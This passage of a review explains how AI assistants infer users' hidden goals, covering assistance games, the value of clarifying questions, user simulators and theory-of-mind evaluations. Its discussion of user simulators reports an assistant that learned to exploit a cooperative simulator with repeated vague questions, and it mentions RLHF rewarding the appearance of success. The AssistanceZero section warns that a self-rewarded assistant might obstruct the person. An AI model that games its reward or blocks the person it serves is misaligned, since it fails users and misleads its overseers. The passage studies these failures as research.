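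Rational Speech Acts can't explain this as it stands, because it assumes that both partners already agree on what each word means. Hawkins and colleagues have each partner infer the other's meanings instead:

P(partner's meanings | conversation) ∝ P(conversation | partner's meanings) × P(partner's meanings | community)

The last term is what the listener expects of anyone in that community. A doctor can expect a colleague to know what a "sclerotic aorta" is but shouldn't expect a patient to. The term before it comes from the speaker's equation.

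Suppose that 80% of people in an office usually mean the sales figures when they say "the numbers", and 20% mean the budget. A new user asks for "the numbers" and wants the budget. If people stick to their usual meaning 90% of the time, the probability that this user usually means the budget rises from 0.2 to 0.69, and a second such request raises it to 0.95. The assistant's expectations about everyone else should change much less. But if several colleagues also use the phrase to mean the budget, its expectations about new users change too. An assistant could learn a company's jargon this way from ten employees and use it to interpret requests from the eleventh.

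Shorthand also depends on what else is around. People who call something "the shoe" switch to "the pennyloafer" when other shoes appear, and many keep the longer name after the other shoes are gone. An assistant that always shortened its names for things would not match this pattern.

Developers can train language models to form such habits. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models that learned to refer to images more briefly as a game went on. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that models improved significantly at this kind of game after training on data from ordinary human conversations that didn't include the game. The second result is more useful for assistants because users won't play a reference game first.

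Adapting to a partner also means learning when not to guess the details they leave out. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build block structures for two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. With Pia, it was always safe to assume the same colour or number as in the previous structure. With Lisa, that assumption was wrong in eight of twelve such instructions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 made the assumption for Pia in 89% to 98% of cases, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became clearly less confident with Lisa.

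The models didn't act on the difference between Lisa and Pia. In a second version, a model could ask for the missing detail by giving up half of what a correct structure earned, so the best strategy was to ask Lisa and trust Pia. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions in 20 rounds, Claude asked about 9, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. People who asked questions in a similar task asked Lisa more often than Pia, even though they never got an answer. Lisa and Pia left out the same amount of information, and only Pia's omissions were safe to fill in. But when asked to compare the two, the models said that Lisa left out information more often.

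## Helping while unsure of the goal

The models that asked Lisa and Pia the same number of questions weren't weighing the inconvenience of a question against the mistakes it prevents. To do that, an assistant has to consider how sure it is of the goal, how bad a mistake would be and how much a question bothers the user. An assistance game is a formal problem in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. It combines all three factors in one calculation.

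### One goal that only the person knows

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) define this problem with a finite list of goals, such as dishes to cook or folders to find on a computer. The person picks one, then takes turns with the assistant, which may choose to do nothing. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. All rewards and penalties are measured from the person's point of view, so the assistant does well only if the person does.

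In that version, the person behaves in some fixed way and the assistant adapts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a second player who can also adapt. Both players try to maximize the same quantity:

value = expected sum over turns t of γ^(t−1) × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

Here θ is the goal, R is the reward for one turn, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make early rewards count for more. The person's choices can depend on θ, while the assistant's can depend only on what it has seen so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person may do better by acting differently from how they would alone, because a detour that reveals the goal can lead to help that more than makes up for the reward lost by taking it. The participants who showed an onlooker which coloured tiles were safe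 took this kind of detour.

The assistant therefore needs to know how the person decides which actions to take and which to pass over. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses this point, and its running example is a person building one of two shapes from blocks. The larger shape contains every block of the smaller one plus an extra block. Suppose the person starts with a block that both shapes share. If people place blocks in no particular order, this reveals little about which shape they want. But if they try to show their goal early, someone building the larger shape would probably have started with the extra block, so the smaller shape is now more likely. This is the same reasoning that linked "blue" to the blue square.

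Fern and colleagues prove that finding the assistant's best strategy is, in general, PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result, which means no efficient method is known. But they also show that an assistant using a simple strategy can perform nearly as well as one that knows the goal if the person is competent, accepts any help that serves the goal, and loses nothing when the help is useless.

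The strategy is to offer help with the step the person is most likely to take next. In the simplest case, each goal calls for one particular step. If the offer is wrong, the person has taken a different step that the assistant considered at most 50% likely, so the assistant can rule out goals that together had at least half of the probability. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant would make fewer than ten wrong offers before it found the right one. Fern and colleagues report that assistants built on their framework substantially reduced people's work in two game-like tasks.

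*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the two partners play many rounds and have to learn how to work together. Its algorithms eventually achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, and many real tasks are probably easier.

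### What a question is worth

Useless help often does harm, so an assistant can't always offer its best guess. Suppose a user with two meetings on Thursday writes "cancel Thursday's meeting", and the assistant is 70% sure which one they mean. Cancelling the right meeting is worth 10 points, and cancelling the wrong one is worth −10. Asking first subtracts 1 point and always gets a correct answer.

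acting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

asking = 10 − 1 = 9

If p is the probability of the more likely meeting, acting is worth 20p − 10, so asking is better when p is below 0.95. The table changes one detail of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of acting | Value of asking | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 0.95 |
| A mistake costs 100 | −23 | 9 | 0.99 |
| A question costs 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.75 |
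| The answer is right only 90% of the time | 4 | 7 | 0.85 |
| The user can correct a mistake, at a cost of 2 | 9.4 | 9 | 0.50 |

In the last row, asking is never worthwhile, because the more likely of two meetings always has a probability of at least 0.5. An assistant with one fixed confidence threshold would get several of these cases wrong.

A question is also useless if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. In the puzzle with two red doors, Door 3 was the better choice for both gems, so asking which gem the person wanted would only have delayed them. A method that picks questions by how much uncertainty they remove would still rate that question highly.

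Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this calculation to language models. Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on CLIPS, is a co-author. Unlike CLIPS, the new system, REVOIR, can ask the user questions. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's possible answers, updates the scores after each one and estimates how good its best response would then be. It averages these estimates over the possible answers and subtracts a penalty for making the user read the question and write an answer. REVOIR asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now, which includes the value of any correction the user might give.

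In one test, an assistant prepared meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR used the language model Llama 3.1 70B without further training. With examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked roughly one-fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, REVOIR performed about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

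A second test used ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very little at any reasoning setting above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the extra reasoning went into improving the answer rather than checking whether the model had understood the question. That would be a problem for developers who expect reasoning models to learn when to ask without being taught.

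In a version with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, simulated users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, as the last row of the table suggests it should, while the other methods asked more.

All the users were simulated, although human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it would undervalue a question like "Is this for work?" if the answer helped only by making a more useful second question possible.

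### A house with a hidden plan

REVOIR works with a handful of possible meanings at a time, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations. Only the person can see the blueprint, and the two can't talk. When either of them places or breaks a block, both gain 1 point if the change brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point if it moves it further away.

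If a correct placement earns one point and a wrong one loses one, an assistant that is 80% sure an empty location should contain stone will earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average by placing stone there. If it is only 40% sure, it will lose 0.2 points on average, so it is better to wait and keep watching the person.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After a lot of tuning, the best version built 7% of the house. They suspect PPO failed because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. The best version was also rewarded only for the assistant's own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous. An assistant with that reward might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

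Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's actions look promising, and how many points the rest of the game will bring. A tree search then tries out possible futures. It chooses an action for the assistant, samples a likely action for the person, and scores the pair by averaging over the possible houses:

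expected reward = Σ P(house | history) × R(state, both actions; house)

The search repeats this many times and favours the actions that turned out best. The network learns by playing with a simulated person. The training program has access to the blueprint and the simulated person's actions, so it can correct the network's predictions.

This form of inverse planning doesn't need a list of goals, because the network has learned from other houses what usually goes where and predicts each location separately. Designers can't directly copy this location-by-location prediction for a wedding plan or a legal brief, which doesn't divide into a thousand locations with ten possible contents each.

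Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that imitated people. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and it acted only when it was confident. The second was the first assistant, trained further on recordings of a human expert helping someone build. These two stages of training correspond to the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning of language models. The table shows how each assistant did with a simulated builder.

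| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretrained imitator | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned imitator | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The imitator was fine-tuned on recordings of only nine games with the expert, so it was a weak stand-in for an assistant that has learned from vast amounts of text. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out RLHF, because it is hard to rate a single move, such as a step to the left, on its own. The comparison shows that practising with a simulated partner can work far better than copying a few demonstrations, but it doesn't show that assistance games beat the full training of a modern language model.

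Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample is small, but everyone tried every assistant, and the gap between 1.7 and 3.1 is much larger than the uncertainty in either rating.

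Participants were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, whereas an assistant that took the correction literally would have left them.

The tree search was needed only for training. In a separate test, the network built 27% of the house whether or not it searched before each move. If this also holds for language, an assistant could learn from slow planning and still respond quickly.

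### Which simulated person to practise with

AssistanceZero learned what to expect from people by playing with a human model, which predicts what a person will do. If the model is wrong, the assistant will learn to help a partner who behaves differently from real people, as the Overcooked agents did when they practised with copies of themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three types.

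Two of the models maximized reward. They had access to the blueprint and were trained to build it efficiently, and one included enough randomness to approximate the softmax. Three only imitated people. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with a human helper, and trained networks on different parts of this data to predict each move. The other three combined the approaches using piKL, a tree search that looks for moves that earn points but concentrates on those the imitation model rates as likely.

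The table shows both reward maximizers and the best model of every other type. The prediction error is the average of −ln P(action), where P is the probability the model assigned to the action taken by a person building alone. The other columns show how much of the house was complete after a given time.

| Human model | Prediction error | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
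| Reward maximizer (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward maximizer (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 15% to the action the person took. This is good, since there are over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. The PPO model's error of 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A model that gave every action the same probability would have had an error of about 10. The PPO model did worse than this because it gave high probabilities to efficient moves that people didn't make. An assistant in the office kitchen makes the same kind of mistake when it sets β too high.

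The imitation model predicted single moves best but built at about half the speed of people. Small errors add up over a whole game, because one odd move leads to a situation that none of the 18 recorded games contained, where the next move is likely to be even odder. Adding planning made the model's predictions slightly worse but brought its speed close to that of people.

A designer still has to decide how much planning to add. The simulated builder finished 60% of the house in five minutes with more planning and 36% with less, while people finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between that matched people's speed and kept the prediction error low. Like β, this setting describes how closely people pursue their goals, and it probably has to be refitted for each new task.

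The researchers trained one assistant with each of eight models of human behaviour, then tested every assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the imitation and planning models did best overall, and those trained with reward maximizers did worst. Only one of these assistants was later tested with real people, so the ranking is based on simulated partners. It is still plausible, because the winning models also behaved most like people.

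The definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use assumes, for simplicity, that a person responds only to the current state of the game and the goal. But giving an imitation model a memory of earlier moves also reduced its error, from 2.13 to 1.89. They suggest that memory lets one model represent builders of different skill. Users of office software probably vary in skill at least as much.

These results fit the pattern from the gambling experiments, in which theory helped most when data were scarce. Eighteen games were enough to learn what people's moves look like but not how people finish a house. The assumption that people plan towards the blueprint made up for the missing data.

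### From builders to chat users

Chat has no blueprint or short list of legal moves, but there are far more recordings of it. Even so, most developers who train or test assistants with a user simulator, a program that plays the user, just prompt a language model to take the role. In the benchmark *ToolTurns* (November 2026), the language model Qwen3-32B plays a user who reveals missing details, such as dates and places, when the assistant asks for them. This method is cheap and needs no data from real people.

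Such simulated users are too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant trained with a cooperative simulator and rewarded for gaining information. It soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add, and the simulator responded to each vague question by revealing the next part of its goal. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulated user to discourage such questions. Real users would probably have found the original assistant useless, since they would have had to work out what it needed to know.

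Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of user simulator matters to real users. They started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used a language model to summarize what each user was trying to do. During training, the simulator was given this summary, but the assistant was not. After the two exchanged up to five messages each, two other language models that also had the summary scored the assistant's helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant towards higher scores.

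The experiment varied only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user who makes vague requests and occasional mistakes. Another was the same model after further training on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

In the test with people, 283 participants chose something to write, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player beat the original, untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the original in 58.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the role-player in 57.3%. These are modest gains of about a third of a point on the Bradley-Terry scale.

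Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-player more realistic. One version started from a real user's first message, and another also took on random personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The table compares the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, and in new simulated conversations that the judges scored from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the original on WildBench | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the fitted simulator |
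|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personas as well | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fitted to real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the basic role-player, all four assistants score about 88, up from 68.5 for the original. A developer who tested with the same simulator would conclude that all of them had improved greatly. The differences appear only with the more realistic user and grow as the conversation goes on.

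When Suh and colleagues switched the role-player to a newer and larger language model, the assistant's results didn't improve significantly. Larger fitted simulators did help, raising the win rate on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%. A stronger model probably makes the role-player more fluent without making it more typical of real users. For example, role-players almost never ended the conversation, while the fitted simulator usually predicted correctly when a real user would stop.

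The fitted simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on finding the right answer, whereas a good story depends on what the user likes.

As a control, the researchers trained another assistant without any simulator, by having it write single replies to real conversations. On WildBench it did as well as the assistant trained with the fitted simulator, and better than all those trained with role-players. Much of the benefit may therefore come from exposure to real users' messages rather than from practising whole conversations. But WildBench tests only one reply at a time, so it can't give credit for a question that helps later in the conversation. In longer simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator did slightly better with every kind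 of user. The researchers didn't compare the two assistants in conversations with real people.

The study also used small assistants, with at most 3 billion parameters, and only English conversations. The fitted simulator learned from people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and users may respond differently to a better assistant. But a second simulator, fitted to conversations with later models, gave the same ranking.

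### Data against theory

Suh and colleagues' results seem at first to favour data over theory. Their best simulator contains no formula for how people choose and learned only what users type.

But the role-player that lost to the fitted simulator wasn't a cognitive model either. It was a language model imitating a user, and nobody had fitted it to people's behaviour. The result is strong evidence against simulators that nobody has checked against real users, but we can learn little from it about tested theories. The fitted simulator also keeps part of the structure that cognitive scientists recommend. It predicts behaviour from a given goal, which makes it a forward model in Ho and Griffiths' sense.

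The amount of data probably explains why imitation had to be combined with planning in Minecraft but did well alone in chat. Suh and colleagues had about 15,000 times as many recorded conversations as Laidlaw and colleagues had games. Suh and colleagues didn't test imitation combined with planning, which might have done even better. The combination might help most in specialized work, such as tax or medical software, where recordings of users are scarce.

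Some newer simulators model more of the user's mind. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), training on real conversations is now a standard way to build a simulator. The paper adds the simulated user's own judgement of each reply. A simulator that learns only from the words may treat two users who type "ok, thanks" alike, even when one is satisfied and the other has given up.

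### Applying the recipe to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a language model in an assistance game. Messages replace moves, and the state of the game is the conversation so far. The hidden goal is a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model plays the user, preferably after further training on real chats, and another judges at the end whether the assistant has completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

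They expect two benefits. First, an assistant that is rewarded at the end of a conversation has a reason to ask questions early on, whereas standard RLHF compares single replies and so discourages questions whose benefit comes later. Second, because the judge knows the real task, the assistant gains less from merely appearing successful to the user. Rewarding that appearance is a known weakness of RLHF.

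Suh and colleagues, who cite Laidlaw and colleagues' work, have carried out most of this sketch. Their assistant has to infer a hidden goal over several turns, while their simulator and judges have access to it. They left out the separate prediction of the goal and the search over possible futures, which accounted for the better results in Minecraft. Instead, their training method adjusts the assistant directly from the score, much as PPO does.

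PPO failed in Minecraft because nearly everything the untrained assistant tried was wrong. This may be less of a problem for language, since a pretrained language model already gives reasonable answers. But participants in Suh and colleagues' study only judged which replies were better, which doesn't show whether the assistant had learned to ask when it was unsure. REVOIR keeps explicit guesses about the goal and weighs the value of asking, but only when it responds, and it learns nothing from the outcome. A natural next step would be to train an assistant on conversations planned by REVOIR, as AssistanceZero's network learns from its tree search. The best evidence that the full method helps people is still the study in which 16 people built houses in Minecraft.

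### When the user doesn't know either

An assistance game assumes that the person knows the goal from the start. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) objects that many users haven't formed one yet. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech may not know whether it should be funny until they have read a funny version. If the user in the example with the two meetings couldn't answer the assistant's question, the value of asking would fall from 9 to 3, because asking subtracts 1 and the assistant would still have to guess. The assistant would do better to show the user two short drafts.

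*DiscoverLLM* builds simulated users who work out what they want during the conversation. In principle, an assistance game could also represent such a person as someone who receives evidence about their own goal. The assistant would then have a reason to provide that evidence, and its drafts would partly determine what the person ends up wanting.

An assistant can also help without inferring the goal at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes that an assistant should quickly bring people to a point where they have many options. For coding, the assistant writes the longest continuation that is predictable enough, as measured by a language model, then stops. The programmer still makes the important design decisions but doesn't have to type the routine parts.

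This avoids the risk of pursuing the wrong goal and leaves the interesting work to the user, but it limits the assistant to what almost anyone would have written next. The pretrained imitator in Minecraft followed a similar rule, acting only when it was confident of the person's next move. It built about 2% of the house. The rule should save programmers more work than it saved the builders, because programs contain far more routine text than houses contain predictable blocks. But an assistant following it would not have removed the rest of the wall after the person broke a single block, because that required a guess about how high the person wanted the wall.

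## Theory of mind in language-model assistants

A designer has little reason to add an explicit model of the user if training already gives language models a good enough understanding of people. Researchers have disagreed since early 2023 about how to test whether it does.

### Tests of false belief

The dispute began with a test that psychologists use with children. In one version, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who can separate Sam's beliefs from the facts will answer that Sam expects chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 stories like this one. GPT-3.5 assigned "chocolate" a probability of 99%, and Kosinski concluded that such models did about as well as nine-year-olds. He later wrote 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*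 (2025).

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details in the stories. When a bag mislabelled as chocolate was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another test, an accidental extra space in the prompt changed the answer.

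Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorized answers and not learned to multiply. This is a good argument about whether a model has a general ability, but in some cases the model may have misunderstood the physical properties of the bags rather than what people believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later research in which many of these errors disappeared once the story spelled out the physical implications, for example that people can see through clear plastic.

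A more serious problem for assistants is that a model can identify what someone believes and then fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

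In an updated version of the paper, GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the first kind of question correctly, 64.4% of the second and 40.0% of the third. Guessing would score 50% on each, so the 40.0% suggests a systematic error in which the model judges Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. GPT-5 was also worse at predicting behaviour, the second kind of question, than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from about a year earlier, which scored 84.1%.

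An assistant with this weakness could recognize that a user hasn't seen the latest version of a contract and still expect the user to act on the new terms. Reminding the models of their own answers to the first question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the third question from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 15.3% to 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference to either model's score.

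*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. When asked, GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played.

### Where newer models stand

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested newer models on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 answered 72.6% correctly on average, with scores ranging from 48.7% on one set to 86.9% on another.

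The researchers then made the models work through each story in a fixed order. For each person and each event, the system records what that person could observe, what they would believe as a result, and what they would do given that belief and their goal. This is a forward model in Ho and Griffiths' sense, with beliefs included. The procedure raised GPT-5.4's average to 95.6%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 50.7% to 92.3%. When the researchers let the models overrule the recorded reasoning, accuracy fell, because many of the conclusions the models rejected were correct.

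But a version with hand-written rules and no language model scored 100% on one of the five tests, ToMi, and only 6.75% on another, BigToM. Qian and colleagues refined these rules using the test questions, though not the answers. They warn that some tests may overstate what models understand, since a program that only follows rules about who was in the room can pass them.

Even specialists don't agree on what theory-of-mind tests should measure. *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describes a wide gap between what scientists and engineers mean by the term. The psychologist Geoff Bird, who spoke at the workshop, called on the field to abandon inadequate tests.

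Models released since May 2026 will probably score higher when asked directly. For an assistant, however, it matters more whether a higher score leads to better help.

### Higher scores without better help

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four techniques that other researchers had developed to raise theory-of-mind scores and measured their effects in conversation. The "foresee and reflect" prompt tells the model to anticipate the user's needs and likely next questions before it answers, and the "perspective-taking" prompt tells it to estimate what the user already knows and wants. The other two techniques train the model on theory-of-mind stories, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Gong and Chen's team adapted all four to conversation, for example by rewriting the training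 stories to make the main character "I".

The researchers applied the techniques to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but used reinforcement learning only on Llama. In simulated conversations, the models first helped users with questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They then provided counselling, which the researchers scored for qualities such as listening, empathy and safety. The table shows the overall results.

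| Model | Problem-solving: correct answers | Counselling: score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 7.37 |
| with foresee and reflect | 83.4% | 7.58 |
| with perspective-taking | 82.6% | 7.58 |
| with fine-tuning | 83.3% | 7.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4% | 7.37 |
| with foresee and reflect | 71.0% | 7.39 |
| with perspective-taking | 69.9% | 7.49 |
| with fine-tuning | 69.6% | 7.36 |
| with reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 7.38 |

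None of the techniques significantly improved problem-solving. The only significant change in any subject was in physics, where fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.8% to 68.2%. Tests of coding and document editing with a simulated user showed no significant gain either.

Both prompts significantly raised GPT-4o's counselling score, and perspective-taking raised Llama's. On a second set of conversations about emotional support, all three techniques significantly improved GPT-4o. But the two kinds of training lowered Llama's ethics scores on both sets, and reinforcement learning lowered them most, from 5.92 to 5.52 on the second set.

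Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people, who each chose a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. With GPT-4o's four versions, the average rank would be 2.5 if people had no preference. The averages ranged from 2.43 for perspective-taking to 2.56 for fine-tuning, with the original model at 2.53. The differences weren't significant for either GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). People evidently didn't notice the improvement measured by the counselling scores, or didn't agree on whether it was an improvement.

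This is good evidence that a modest gain on theory-of-mind tests doesn't make an assistant noticeably more helpful. It is weaker evidence about large gains, because most of the techniques hardly changed the test scores. On a test of nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.0% to at most 52.0%. On another test, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. The exception is Llama with reinforcement learning, whose score on the second test rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. It still solved no more problems and became a slightly worse counsellor on one of the two sets.

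Both base models date from 2024, and Llama 3.1 8B was small even then. A newer model might benefit less from such techniques, or it might make better use of them. The problem-solving, coding and editing tests used only simulated users, so nobody knows whether real users would have noticed a difference in those tasks.

### A second agent that remembers the developer

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds information about the particular user, which Gong and colleagues' techniques lack. It pairs a coding agent with a second agent dedicated to modelling the developer. The coding agent can consult the second agent during a session, and has it update its memory afterwards.

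The memory has three levels. The lowest holds complete records of past sessions. The middle level has a summary of each session, including what the developer was trying to do, how they communicated and which coding practices they preferred. The top level combines these summaries into one profile. When the coding agent asks for advice, the second agent starts from the profile, looks up older sessions if it needs to, and replies with suggestions.

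Suppose a developer asks for a web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, and there are two suitable libraries. The request contains no evidence about which one they prefer, so even a model that reasoned perfectly about the request alone would give each a probability of 0.5. If developers stick to their usual library 90% of the time, one earlier session with the second library raises the probability that it is their usual one to 0.9, and two raise it to 0.99.

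To test the design, Zhou and colleagues collected 453 real sessions between developers and coding agents and derived 15 developer profiles from them. They combined these profiles with 500 software problems and replaced the full problem descriptions with vague requests. GPT-5 played the developer in each case, following one of the profiles, and the agents could ask it questions and search 20 past sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, ToM-SWE solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the same coding agent without the second agent, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%). The simulated developers also gave ToM-SWE a higher average rating, 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.57.

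With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, letting the coding agent search the raw records of old sessions lowered its success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a smaller trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a single agent that handled both the coding and the model of the user solved 27% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues think that one agent struggles to keep track of so much material, and that the useful step is turning past conversations into specific constraints. A cheap model can do much of this. With GPT-5 nano as the second agent, the success rate was 38.0% on a sample of 100 problems, for about two cents a session.

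The size of the improvement needs explaining because unit tests decided success, and they don't measure whether the code suits the developer's taste. Part of the gain probably comes from learning how to question these particular simulated developers. They had the full problem description, but some answered only one question at a time or refused to answer if the agent asked too many, so an agent that knew this could obtain the missing details more reliably. GPT-5 had also rewritten the old sessions to match the profiles more closely, so the simulated developers' habits were more consistent than those of real people.

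The second agent still helped on a benchmark without past sessions, but much less. ToM-SWE solved 63.4% of the problems, compared with 51.9% for the ordinary coding agent.

Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks in their own work. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions, such as keeping edits small or adding tests for a new function. The developers accepted 86% of them, 74.1% as they were and 12.1% with changes. Suggestions did worst when the request was extremely vague.

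This is encouraging, but there was no control group, and the researchers make no claim about productivity. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and many developers would agree to add tests whether or not the system had learned anything about them. One developer said the suggestions contained rules already present in their earlier conversations. That would save some typing, which is useful, but less so than understanding what someone wants.

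Mistakes in a stored model can also persist, while a wrong guess within one conversation does less damage because the next conversation starts without it. A paper in Alon and colleagues' volume describes SAMI, an agent that has introduced students with shared interests in an online degree programme with over 11,000 users. SAMI might record Seoul as the home of someone who wrote that they worked in Atlanta but were born in Seoul. Users often asked for corrections, so the developers designed a version that traces such an error, fixes the entry and explains what went wrong.

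### Predicting the reply before sending the draft

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026) describes an assistant, CToM, that learns to predict how the user will reply to a draft and uses the prediction to improve the draft before sending it. It does this without a stored profile of the user. On a smaller scale, the speaker in Rational Speech Acts similarly chooses words according to how a listener would interpret them.

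At each turn, CToM asks a question, writes a draft or submits its last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it also writes a prediction of the user's reply. Fixed rules then classify the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. If the label is "unsatisfied", CToM revises the draft up to three times before showing it to the user.

The assistant learns from two signals. The first is how well it predicted the reply:

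prediction loss = −ln P(user's actual reply | conversation, draft)

Users never see the discarded drafts, so during training the researchers ask a simulated user how it would have replied to each of them. The second signal is a reward for the whole conversation:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

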